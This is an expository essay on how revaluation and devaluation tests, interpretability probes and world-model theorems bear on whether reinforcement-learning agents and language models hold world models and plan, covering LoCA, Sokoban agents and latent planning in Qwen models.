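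When Lampinen and colleagues put earlier episodes from the same maze into the agent's context, it found the unpracticed objects significantly more often, though still far less often than the trained ones. In the codebook task, the same method almost completely solved the problem. Like a replay buffer, it combines old experience with a new goal, but it does so when the agent makes a choice rather than between choices. However, the researchers selected the useful episodes themselves, and an agent on its own would have to find them. The networks also had to practice using their context during training, and without that practice, retrieval brought accuracy on the unpracticed codebook pairs to only about 6%.

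Latent learning in these experiments concerns what a finished network can do. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, use the term for something else, a training schedule. They took small language models and first trained them on their own answers to mathematics problems, treating every answer as equally good, right or wrong. Then they continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They compared these models with others that received rewards throughout. The figures are average scores over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

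| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Surprisingly, all six models improved without rewards. Xiong and colleagues explain this by assuming that a model already tends toward better answers, so training on its own answers strengthens that tendency. A rat in a new maze has no such tendency and has to learn the layout.

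The advantage in the last column is small, from 0.4 to 3.1 points. For Llama 3B, the unrewarded phase lowered the score on three of the six benchmarks. The overall gain comes mainly from two small competition sets, with about two more questions answered correctly on each. Because the weights change in both phases, the experiment doesn't show whether a model with frozen weights can use something it learned incidentally.

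### Making an outcome worthless for a language-model agent

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed the closest equivalent of Adams and Dickinson's experiment on a language-model agent, but nobody seems to have run it. They want to find out which of two theories could explain compulsive behavior, in which people repeat an action despite its bad consequences: a weak grasp of what actions lead to, or habits that have become too strong.

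The agent would first learn by reward which response to give to each cue, with one copy training briefly and an identical copy training at length. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, either silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or by telling the agent. The test would give no feedback, like the extinction test in rats. The two theories predict different results:

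| | After brief training | After long training | Does the agent know which response earns what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Keeps responding | Keeps responding | Poorly |
| Excess habit | Stops | Keeps responding | Yes |

The silent and spoken versions test different things. If the agent's weights keep changing while the outcome gives no reward, the silent version resembles phase 2 of LoCA and tests whether that training also changes the earlier response. If the weights are frozen, the agent can use the unrewarded outcomes only if they stay in its context until the test.

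Telling the agent that an outcome has lost its value puts the new value into its context, but the link between response and outcome stays in its weights. Suppose reward training has taught an agent to use one tool that earns blue tokens and another that earns green ones, and the experimenter then tells it that blue tokens are worthless. To stop using the first tool, the agent must recover from its weights that this tool earns blue tokens. Reward training makes the response more likely but need not teach the agent to predict what the response earns. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that this step could fail even if the agent follows instructions perfectly. An agent that first writes down what each tool earned might do better, because that knowledge would then be in its context. The experimenter should also include a second outcome that keeps its value, as Adams and Dickinson did, since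 an agent might respond less to everything after reading that something is worthless.

The spoken version has a further problem that doesn't arise with rats. A language model's training text contains descriptions of these experiments and of how people and animals behave in them. Binz and Schulz had this concern about twelve classic puzzles that they gave GPT-3 alongside the two-step task. GPT-3 answered a well-known card puzzle correctly but failed when they changed only the order of the cards.

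Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that a program generates many of CogBench's tasks afresh, which reduces the risk that a model has memorized the answers. But a model can still pick up a published strategy and apply it to new numbers. For example, textbooks explain that a planner should switch after a reward that follows a rare transition. A model that follows this advice is useful to someone who needs the right choice, but its score would not show what it does in an environment that nobody has written about. To test that, the experimenter has to change the task's structure, not just its story, so that the published strategy gives the wrong answer, for instance by reversing the transitions without notice.

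When the change reaches the model as text, Schulz and Scheuber suggest measuring the problem by showing the same text to at least two models from other developers and asking them to predict the result. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and less anxious ones after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both effects, so the questionnaire scores can't distinguish a model in an anxious state from one that continues a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber expect that other models might also predict the habit pattern in the devaluation experiment, because psychologists have written so much about it. Matching that pattern would then prove little, and the experimenters would have to intervene inside the network.

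When the change is in the weights, there is no text to show to another model as a control. Schulz and Scheuber instead use a "told copy", the same model without the training, given the training history in words. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, reading a description was enough to produce the behavior. If it behaves differently, the training added something, provided the copy can use such descriptions on some other task. In their audit of 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, Schulz and Scheuber found no study of a text-trained model that used either control.

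## What passing or failing implies about a hidden model or hidden planning

Harm van Seijen co-wrote the two LoCA papers that say most about what a pass means, and the papers disagree. In 2020, van Seijen and colleagues accepted that very different internal processes can produce similar behavior, and wrote that artificial agents vary in so many ways that sorting them into model-based and model-free can stop being useful. In 2023, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues called full adaptation to a local change "something impossible to achieve without an internal world model".

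People draw three conclusions about an agent's internal workings from such tests:

1. An agent that passes has a world model.
2. An agent that passes plans at the moment of choice.
3. An agent that fails does not plan.

Drawing conclusions about a hidden model or hidden planning from these tests requires assumptions that the tests don't establish. Inferring a world model from a pass assumes that nothing else could produce a pass. Inferring planning at the moment of choice from a pass also assumes that the agent could not have worked out the answer earlier. Inferring from a failure that the agent doesn't plan assumes that every planner would pass.

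### Replay and what counts as a model

In their remark about internal processes, van Seijen and colleagues cite a proof by Vanseijen and Sutton (2015). *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay* shows that, when estimating the values of states under a fixed policy, a model-free method that replays stored experience can produce exactly the same sequence of estimates as a model-based method.

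In the tabular case, an agent that replays stored experience can compute the same values as a model-based agent. Suppose an agent has left a state ten times without reward, landing in a pink state seven times and a blue state three times. The pink state currently has a value of 0.9 and the blue state 0.5, and the discount is 0.9. A model-based agent turns its counts into probabilities and computes 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.702. A replaying agent averages the targets from its ten records, seven of 0.81 and three of 0.45, and also gets 0.702, because it computes the same sum in a different order. If the two agents' values agree after every step, no test of their behavior can tell them apart.

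Vanseijen and Sutton also describe a general replay method that can imitate a range of algorithms, from the one-step rule that uses each experience once to linear Dyna, which plans with an explicit model. There is no obvious point in that range where an agent starts to have a model. Altahhan's *TD(0)-Replay* calls full replay "model-free planning". In *True Online TD-Replan(λ)* (2025), the agent gets the effect of replaying its entire past at every step, without needing more computation as its experience accumulates.

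A learned model is more flexible than replay, as Pan, Zaheer and colleagues emphasize in *Organizing Experience*. A replay buffer contains only steps the agent has taken, while a learned model can also predict the result of an action the agent has never tried in a given state. A test could distinguish the two by making the right choice depend on an untried step. LoCA does not do this, because the agent can try everything in phase 1.

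Whether adaptation is impossible without a world model therefore depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. By that definition, a Q-learner that fails LoCA also has a world model, since its values reflect which direction T1 lies in, so we learn nothing extra from a pass. If a world model must predict the next state, the claim that adaptation requires one is substantial, but the successor representation is a counterexample. An agent that learned its expected state visits on a random walk passed the test in the corridor without a next-state predictor.

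### Stored routes and tables of anticipated changes

Even simpler agents can pass. Suppose an agent in the 25-cell corridor has learned two fixed routes, one to T1 and one to T2, and remembers the last reward it received at each end. It always takes the route to the end that last gave the higher reward. In task A it goes to T1, where the reward is 4, compared with 2 at T2. After phase 2 the reward at T1 is 1, so it goes to T2. Both choices are optimal from every cell outside the T1-zone, so the agent collects the full return and has a LoCA regret of 0. It stores only two actions per cell and two reward values.

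A smaller reward change would show that the agent with two routes ignores distance. If the reward at T1 drops to 1.5 instead of 1, an agent four to seven steps from T1 should still go there. From seven steps away, T1 is worth 1.5 × 0.97⁷ = 1.21 and T2 is worth 2 × 0.97¹⁷ = 1.19. The agent with two routes would walk to T2 anyway. The LoCA rewards reverse the best choice almost everywhere, so a model-free learner's failure is easy to see, but the correct behavior is also very simple.

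An agent could also store a separate policy for each change that its designers anticipated or that it met in training. For LoCA in the corridor, this would be a table of 46 entries, listing the best action in each of the 23 cells when T1 last gave a reward of 4 and when it last gave 1. Training can produce such a table without anyone intending it, and the recurrent networks on the two-step task may be an example.

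The table grows quickly with the number of possible changes. If ten rewards can each take two values, it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 columns. Adding twenty passages that may be open or closed multiplies this by about a million. An experimenter can practically rule out a table by drawing changes at random from a set this large, most of which the agent never met in training, but not by using the same single change as every other experimenter.

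### When the agent did its planning

The agents that replay, choose between routes or consult a table all pass without planning when they act. A real example is DreamerV2 with a local-forgetting buffer, which passes LoCA and does all its planning in the background.

LoCA leaves plenty of time for this, because the agent is frozen only during test episodes and may train for thousands of steps between first seeing the new reward and passing a test. LoCA's regret measure also doesn't count computing time, although van Seijen and colleagues mention that neuroscientists sometimes use the time a decision takes as evidence of how someone made it.

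An experimenter can rule out background planning by showing the agent the change and asking for a choice immediately, with its weights frozen. An agent with a stored table of anticipated changes would still pass, so the changes would also have to be numerous and unpredictable. An agent that passed under both conditions would very probably be working out consequences after it learned of the change and before it acted. A language model may do part of this work in the text it writes before it answers.

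### Planners that fail

To pass a revaluation test by planning, an agent must meet four conditions. Its model must be accurate all the way from the test state to the place that changed. The new reward must have replaced the old one in the model. The agent must plan far enough ahead, and it must prefer the outcome that the experimenter considers better. An agent that misses any one of these conditions may fail the test.

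Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute agents' failures on LoCA to two causes, an insufficient world model and insufficient planning. An agent can fail for either reason even if it plans. MuZero and PlaNet both planned before every action and still failed.

A failure is stronger evidence against planning when planners rarely fail. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking an agent is as likely to plan as not, and that 60% of planners and 20% of other agents would pass (these figures are invented). A pass then raises the probability that the agent plans from 50% to 75%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. If 95% of planners would pass, a failure lowers it to about 6%. Control experiments make a failure more informative in this way, because checking that the agent has registered the new reward and can travel the required distance rules out the common reasons for a planner to fail.

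### What competence at many goals proves

Testing an agent on a single local change reveals little about its internal workings, but success on a large enough set of tasks can support a firm conclusion. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show that if an agent that receives a goal as an input is sufficiently competent, the transition probabilities of its environment can be inferred from its choices.

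They measure a goal's difficulty by its depth, the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. A sub-goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine in a fixed series of steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault. The robot should start with the option that is more likely to work, so its first move is evidence of which option that is.

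The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent sees the complete state, and given the same history and goal it always takes the same action.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate, so an agent with δ = 0 does as well as any agent could.

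Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and no failures, the right-hand side is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
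|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

An agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities accurately even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, provided it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. The probabilities of rare transitions are harder to recover. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without its choices showing that the transition ever happens.

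In the proof, the experimenter extracts the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ by giving the agent goals with two alternatives. The agent must go to s and take action a ten times, returning to s after each trial. It can succeed either by landing in s′ at most r times or by landing there more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these alternatives. The experimenter repeats this with different values of r.

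If P is 0.7, the chance of landing in s′ at most six times in ten trials is 0.35, so for r = 6 the best agent bets on "more than six". The chance of at most seven is 0.62, so for r = 7 it bets on "at most seven". From this switch, the experimenter can conclude that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 50 trials, the same method narrows the range to about 0.02 for an agent that never chooses wrongly. A 50-trial goal has a depth of 101, because each trial takes two sub-goals and the opening move adds one. The bound of 0.07 is looser because one formula has to cover agents with any failure rate.

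The theorem places no conditions on the agent's architecture or training. Richens and colleagues also tested the method where their assumptions did not hold, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth their agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

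By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. If option A is the better way to reach the pink state, the agent chooses it whether A leads there 51% or 99% of the time. Lever-press experiments come close to this case.

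### Agents that act at random or see nothing

Two of these assumptions are unrealistic for many agents, which choose partly at random and don't see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both. For an agent that may randomize, with N trials per goal, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

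For P = 0.5, 50 trials and no failures, this is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. At a failure rate of 0.4 it rises to 0.18. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent can reach one half by tossing a coin, and its choices would then reveal nothing about the environment. Exactly one of the two alternatives comes true in any run of trials, so a coin toss is right half the time, and the best possible agent can do at most twice as well.

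Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The agent chooses between landing in s′ on all of n trials and avoiding it on all of m trials. For example, if the probability P of landing in s′ is 0.3, the best agent would rather avoid s′ three times in a row (probability 0.34) than land there once (0.30), but would rather land there once than avoid it four times in a row (0.24). These two choices alone show that P lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

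Cifuentes points out that, in the extension to partial observation, an agent can be optimal at all the goals in the proof even if every state looks the same to it, and its choices still reveal the transition probabilities. Only its first move matters. After that, it can wander at random, because in this kind of environment a random walk eventually returns to every state and the goals have no time limit. The agent can even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

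Cifuentes suggests that the oddity arises because the goals refer to states the agent cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Rewarding speed might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

### A model in the policy and a model the agent uses

The blind agent shows how little it takes for a policy to "contain" a world model in the theorem's sense. Someone who observes enough of the agent's choices can reconstruct the transition probabilities, but the agent may never predict a next state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that the theorem doesn't settle what the agent knows.

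An agent could answer every question in the proof correctly just by looking up its opening move in a table and following a short list of directions for walking to each state. An environment with six states and two actions has 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 transition probabilities, so with 50 either-or questions for each, the table needs 3,600 opening moves. The experimenter could still recover all 72 probabilities from this agent, because the point at which its answers switch records each probability.

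A table of answers for every goal would be too large to store. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals with just two alternatives grows like 2 to the power of 2n|S||A|, where n is the depth of the goals and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For six states, two actions and a depth of 5, that is 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. An agent that is competent at all of them must compute its answers from something much smaller. But the theorem requires competence at only a small set of goals, and it doesn't specify how the agent computes its answers. For the goals in the proof, the agent could do arithmetic on stored odds without simulating a path.

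Another objection is that attributing a model to an agent is too easy. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, it acts as if it maximized some utility under some beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one can fit beliefs and a utility even to an agent that acts at random. They reply that their method recovers the environment's true probabilities, which an experimenter can check, not just beliefs that would rationalize the behavior.

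Richens and colleagues also distance themselves from an older theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. They say it establishes only that a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy might take the same action in every state, in which case it would barely model the environment.

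Richens and colleagues' method can also help with planners whose information is wrong. An agent with an outdated map fails at many goals, so the original theorem doesn't apply to it. But they show that the same questions recover the agent's map, instead of the real environment, when its choices would work well if that map were correct. If a passage has closed and the agent doesn't know, its answers will consistently fit an environment where the passage is open. This would distinguish a planner with old information from an agent with no consistent picture of its environment, but not from a table of old answers.

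### Competence across many changes to the environment

The theorem on goals varies the goals and keeps the environment fixed. An earlier result, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment, which is more like a revaluation test. It shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, a record of which variables influence which others and how strongly.

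Someone might decide whether to carry an umbrella by looking at a barometer, which usually falls before a storm. If a child sets the barometer by hand, its reading no longer carries information about the weather. A person who knows that the weather moves the barometer will ignore the reading, but a person who has learned only that low readings go with storms will take an umbrella on a sunny day if the child set the barometer low. To choose correctly both before and after the change, the person must know that the weather affects the barometer and not the reverse.

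Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change one variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing it at a value or shifting it by a constant. They also allow random mixtures of these. The best policies for all such mixtures are enough to reconstruct the whole causal graph of the variables that affect the agent's utility, together with the probabilities. The reconstruction again uses a point where the best decision changes, in this case as the proportions of a mixture vary. If the policies are only nearly optimal, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies.

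The theorem covers almost all decision problems in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. This narrow class excludes every maze in which the agent's moves determine where it ends up. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, going by its title, extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also takes the utility as fixed, which excludes reward revaluation. The idealized version assumes that the agent knows exactly which change has occurred.

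| | LoCA | Richens and colleagues | Richens and Everitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The reward at one place | The goal | The environment's variables |
| Number of variations | One | Many either-or goals for each transition | All mixtures of local interventions |
| How the agent finds out | By visiting the changed place | The goal is an input | It knows the change |
| Actions affect later states | Yes | Yes | No |
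| What the choices determine | Nothing in general | Transition probabilities | Causal graph and probabilities |

Neither theorem implies that an agent that passes LoCA has a world model. LoCA also violates an assumption of the theorem on goals, because an agent cannot leave the T1-zone once it enters. But to pass LoCA, an agent must discover the change and apply what it learned to places it isn't visiting, which the theorems don't require.

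### Can a revaluation test separate tools from agents?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

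The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. These two probabilities swap if the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, or if the mouse starts slipping with probability 0.75. The mouse is an agent if it would go left when it knows about the change.

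These two changes are a reward revaluation and a transition revaluation, but Kenton and colleagues' test is easier to pass than the animal experiments. Their mouse may discover a change through repeated trials, running to the old side until it learns to switch, as a Q-learner would. Meeting the definition therefore shows that a system can learn, but not whether it plans or acts from habit.

The verdict also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An ordinary thermostat would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if the heater started to cool the room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that a trained policy with frozen weights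 is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. A frozen network that adapts to new information in its context would then count as an agent with respect to the changes it can handle.

Kenton and colleagues offer their definition partly to improve on an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and others, who classify a system as an agent if assuming that it pursues an objective gives a shorter description of its behavior. The earlier proposal considers only what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent. Considering what the system would do under other conditions excludes the rock, but not a table of anticipated changes. For example, a thermostat with one extra line in its program could check whether the room warms up after it switches the heater on, and reverse its rule if the room gets colder. It would then adapt to the change that the simpler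 thermostat missed.

A revaluation test is therefore a poor way to distinguish tools from agents in the sense that matters for safety. A navigation app searches a map and finds a new route as soon as a road closes, so it would easily pass a transition revaluation, yet it is a tool that plans routes to wherever its user asks. The frozen maze agents of Brown and Young would fail a reward revaluation, yet they consistently pursue their trained targets. Adaptation shows that a system can change how it reaches a target, but not who chose the target or whether anyone can change it.

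Kenton and colleagues emphasize that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. To check for this, an experimenter could run the same test twice, once with training switched on and once with the weights frozen. If the agent adapts only with training switched on, it will lose that flexibility when developers stop training and deploy it.

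## Comparing behavioral tests with evidence from inside the network

An agent's internal activity might show whether it is planning with outdated information or not planning at all, even when its behavior can't. Researchers have examined this activity most closely in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

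### What the Sokoban agents can do

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on Sokoban with a model-free algorithm and no world model. Their most reliable design, DRC(3,3), has three layers of memory, each a grid that matches the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a "tick".

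Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, reasoning that a planner should handle unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and improve with more time to think. After a billion training steps, their agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent built around simulated futures. When the number of boxes rose from four, as in all the training levels, to seven, their agent's performance dropped by 3.5%. The agent built around simulated futures had lost 34% in an earlier study.

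In one test of whether extra thinking time helps, the trained agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change during those steps, so the agent gained only extra computation. Its performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

Success on new levels rules out a memorized list of moves, and the gain from waiting shows that the network does useful computation before it acts, but neither result shows what it computes. The network might repeat a rule of thumb that gets more accurate with each pass, without ever representing where a box will end up. Guez and colleagues accepted this possibility because they doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about learned optimizers concerns internal search, so it requires distinguishing a network that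 searches from one that only imitates a planner.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC(3,3) agent and looked for a plan inside it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen.

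A probe received only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer, so it had 160 parameters and could hardly work out a plan by itself. It still did far better than a probe that received the board instead. When Bush and colleagues drew all the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Over successive ticks, these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at once, until they met. Sometimes the initial plan sent two boxes to the same target, or sent a box through a corridor where the agent could not get behind it to push, and the network replaced the faulty part in later ticks. When the agent had to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan matched its later moves better and better.

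Bush and colleagues also built levels to test whether the agent's behavior shows signs of search. Each has a target at the mouth of a dead-end corridor, a box beside that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick reward but seals the corridor. An agent that searches backward from the far end should need more time to discover this in a longer corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is better evidence of search than a general gain from extra time, because the backward-search hypothesis predicts how the gain depends on distance.

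### Rewriting the plan

To find out whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues also altered it. For each answer k, such as "never" or "left", a probe has learned a list of 32 weights, w_k. They added these weights to the activations g at a chosen square (x, y):

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

The experiment used 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The intervention, made inside the network, marked the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, and the same percentage when random weights of similar size were used instead.

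| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box route: probe weights | Box route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The probe's weights did better in every layer, and after the edit the whole decoded plan followed the long route. In another set of levels, which the agent never solved without waiting first, adding one or two arrows of the correct plan let it solve many of them immediately, so the edit replaced the missing thinking time.

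These levels were simple and hand-made. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested the same design on levels that an earlier agent had repeatedly failed. Its probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Rewriting the planned direction of a box produced the matching move in 49.3% of cases. The edit often failed when the move would have trapped the box against a wall. The success rate is 82.5% if an edit counts as successful whenever at least one of the three alternative directions works without such a trap.

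Taufeeque and colleagues also explain why the agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, which looks like bad planning from outside because every step reduces its reward. They compared the plans at the start of such loops with plans at the same point in other episodes, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both wrong and missed predictions. Plans at the start of loops scored 51, compared with 68 in the other episodes, but then improved faster (by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60). Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. The agent was apparently walking in circles to gain time to plan, which a score for efficient movement would penalize.

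### How the routes grow

A probe shows that a plan is present but not how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of this by examining the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, and 59 of them carry routes. One channel, for example, is active wherever the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The difference in channel count doesn't explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

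The weights that connect these channels shift activity by one square in the direction of the push. If a box goes right, the activity spreads to the next square on the right, where the box would land. The network has therefore learned part of a transition model, although nobody trained it to predict the next state. Walls produce negative activity that runs back along a route and erases it, which lets another route take over. Where two routes for the same box compete, the channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. The same structures appeared in four more networks from separate training runs.

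They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' name for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. The routine they found only connects boxes to targets in one game, but it generates alternatives, discards bad ones and selects among the rest, which is most of what people usually mean by search.

### What would happen if a reward changed

None of these researchers changed a trained agent's reward, so the following example is reasoned from the design and is not a result. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent earned 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 per step. A typical 30-step solution earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Suppose the experimenter freezes the weights and changes the reward for finishing from 10 to −20. Solving the level now earns 4 − 20 − 3 = −19. Placing three boxes and then wandering until the 120-step limit earns 3 − 12 = −9,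 so the agent should leave the last box off its target.

It would almost certainly finish the level anyway, because its only input, a picture of the board, doesn't show the reward. Its plans also appear to connect boxes to targets in any situation. Bush and colleagues found that their agent planned such routes even on boards without a player, where no reward was possible. The agent would fail this revaluation test even though it forms a detailed, decodable plan on every level.

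A changed route is different because it is visible in the picture. In all five examples that Bush and colleagues present of a new wall blocking a planned route, the agent formed another plan. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the agent changed its plan in three of five examples. They suspect that it treats some plans as complete and stops searching. If the reasoning about rewards is correct, this agent handles new transitions better than new rewards, whereas people in the 2017 experiments handled new rewards better. The comparison is loose because the agent sees the whole board at once and doesn't have to combine a local observation with a remembered map.

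Changing the cost of steps probably wouldn't affect the agent's choices either. Taufeeque and colleagues found no trace of this cost in the route channels. The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect first. To show this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. If every step earned a reward, an agent that weighed the total reward of each route would choose long routes, but this one should keep choosing whichever route connects first.

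### Language models

Language models usually write out their plans, but they may also plan internally. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for this. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must make it choose earlier words that fit. Their simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to settle on the noun before choosing between "a" and "an".

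The tests covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five reliably produced "a" where it was correct. The two smallest never produced "an", the two middle ones sometimes did, and only the largest did so in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In a similar test with "is" and "are", smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write that there "are" 1 dog, so the error wasn't in their arithmetic.

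Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks to break a model's activity into features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model produced the article. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. Raising them to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely where the model had failed, while raising random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the planned-word features act partly through intermediate features that select the article.

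This is planning one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified the rhyming sound in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line toward a chosen word. All five models are small by the standards of December 2026, so the results show a trend with size but don't establish a limit on what the largest models do.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines both kinds of evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that moved through grids drawn in text. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, but adding a useless object did. In one version the agent needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became worthless, much as a food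 does in outcome devaluation, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its inefficient moves, 75% went toward the key.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and several planned steps. The plans reached further ahead before the model wrote out its reasoning than afterward, when the activations mostly reflected the next move. The agent's moves broadly agreed with the decoded maps. When an agent heads for the wrong square, such a map helps show whether it was acting sensibly on a wrong map or ignoring a correct one.

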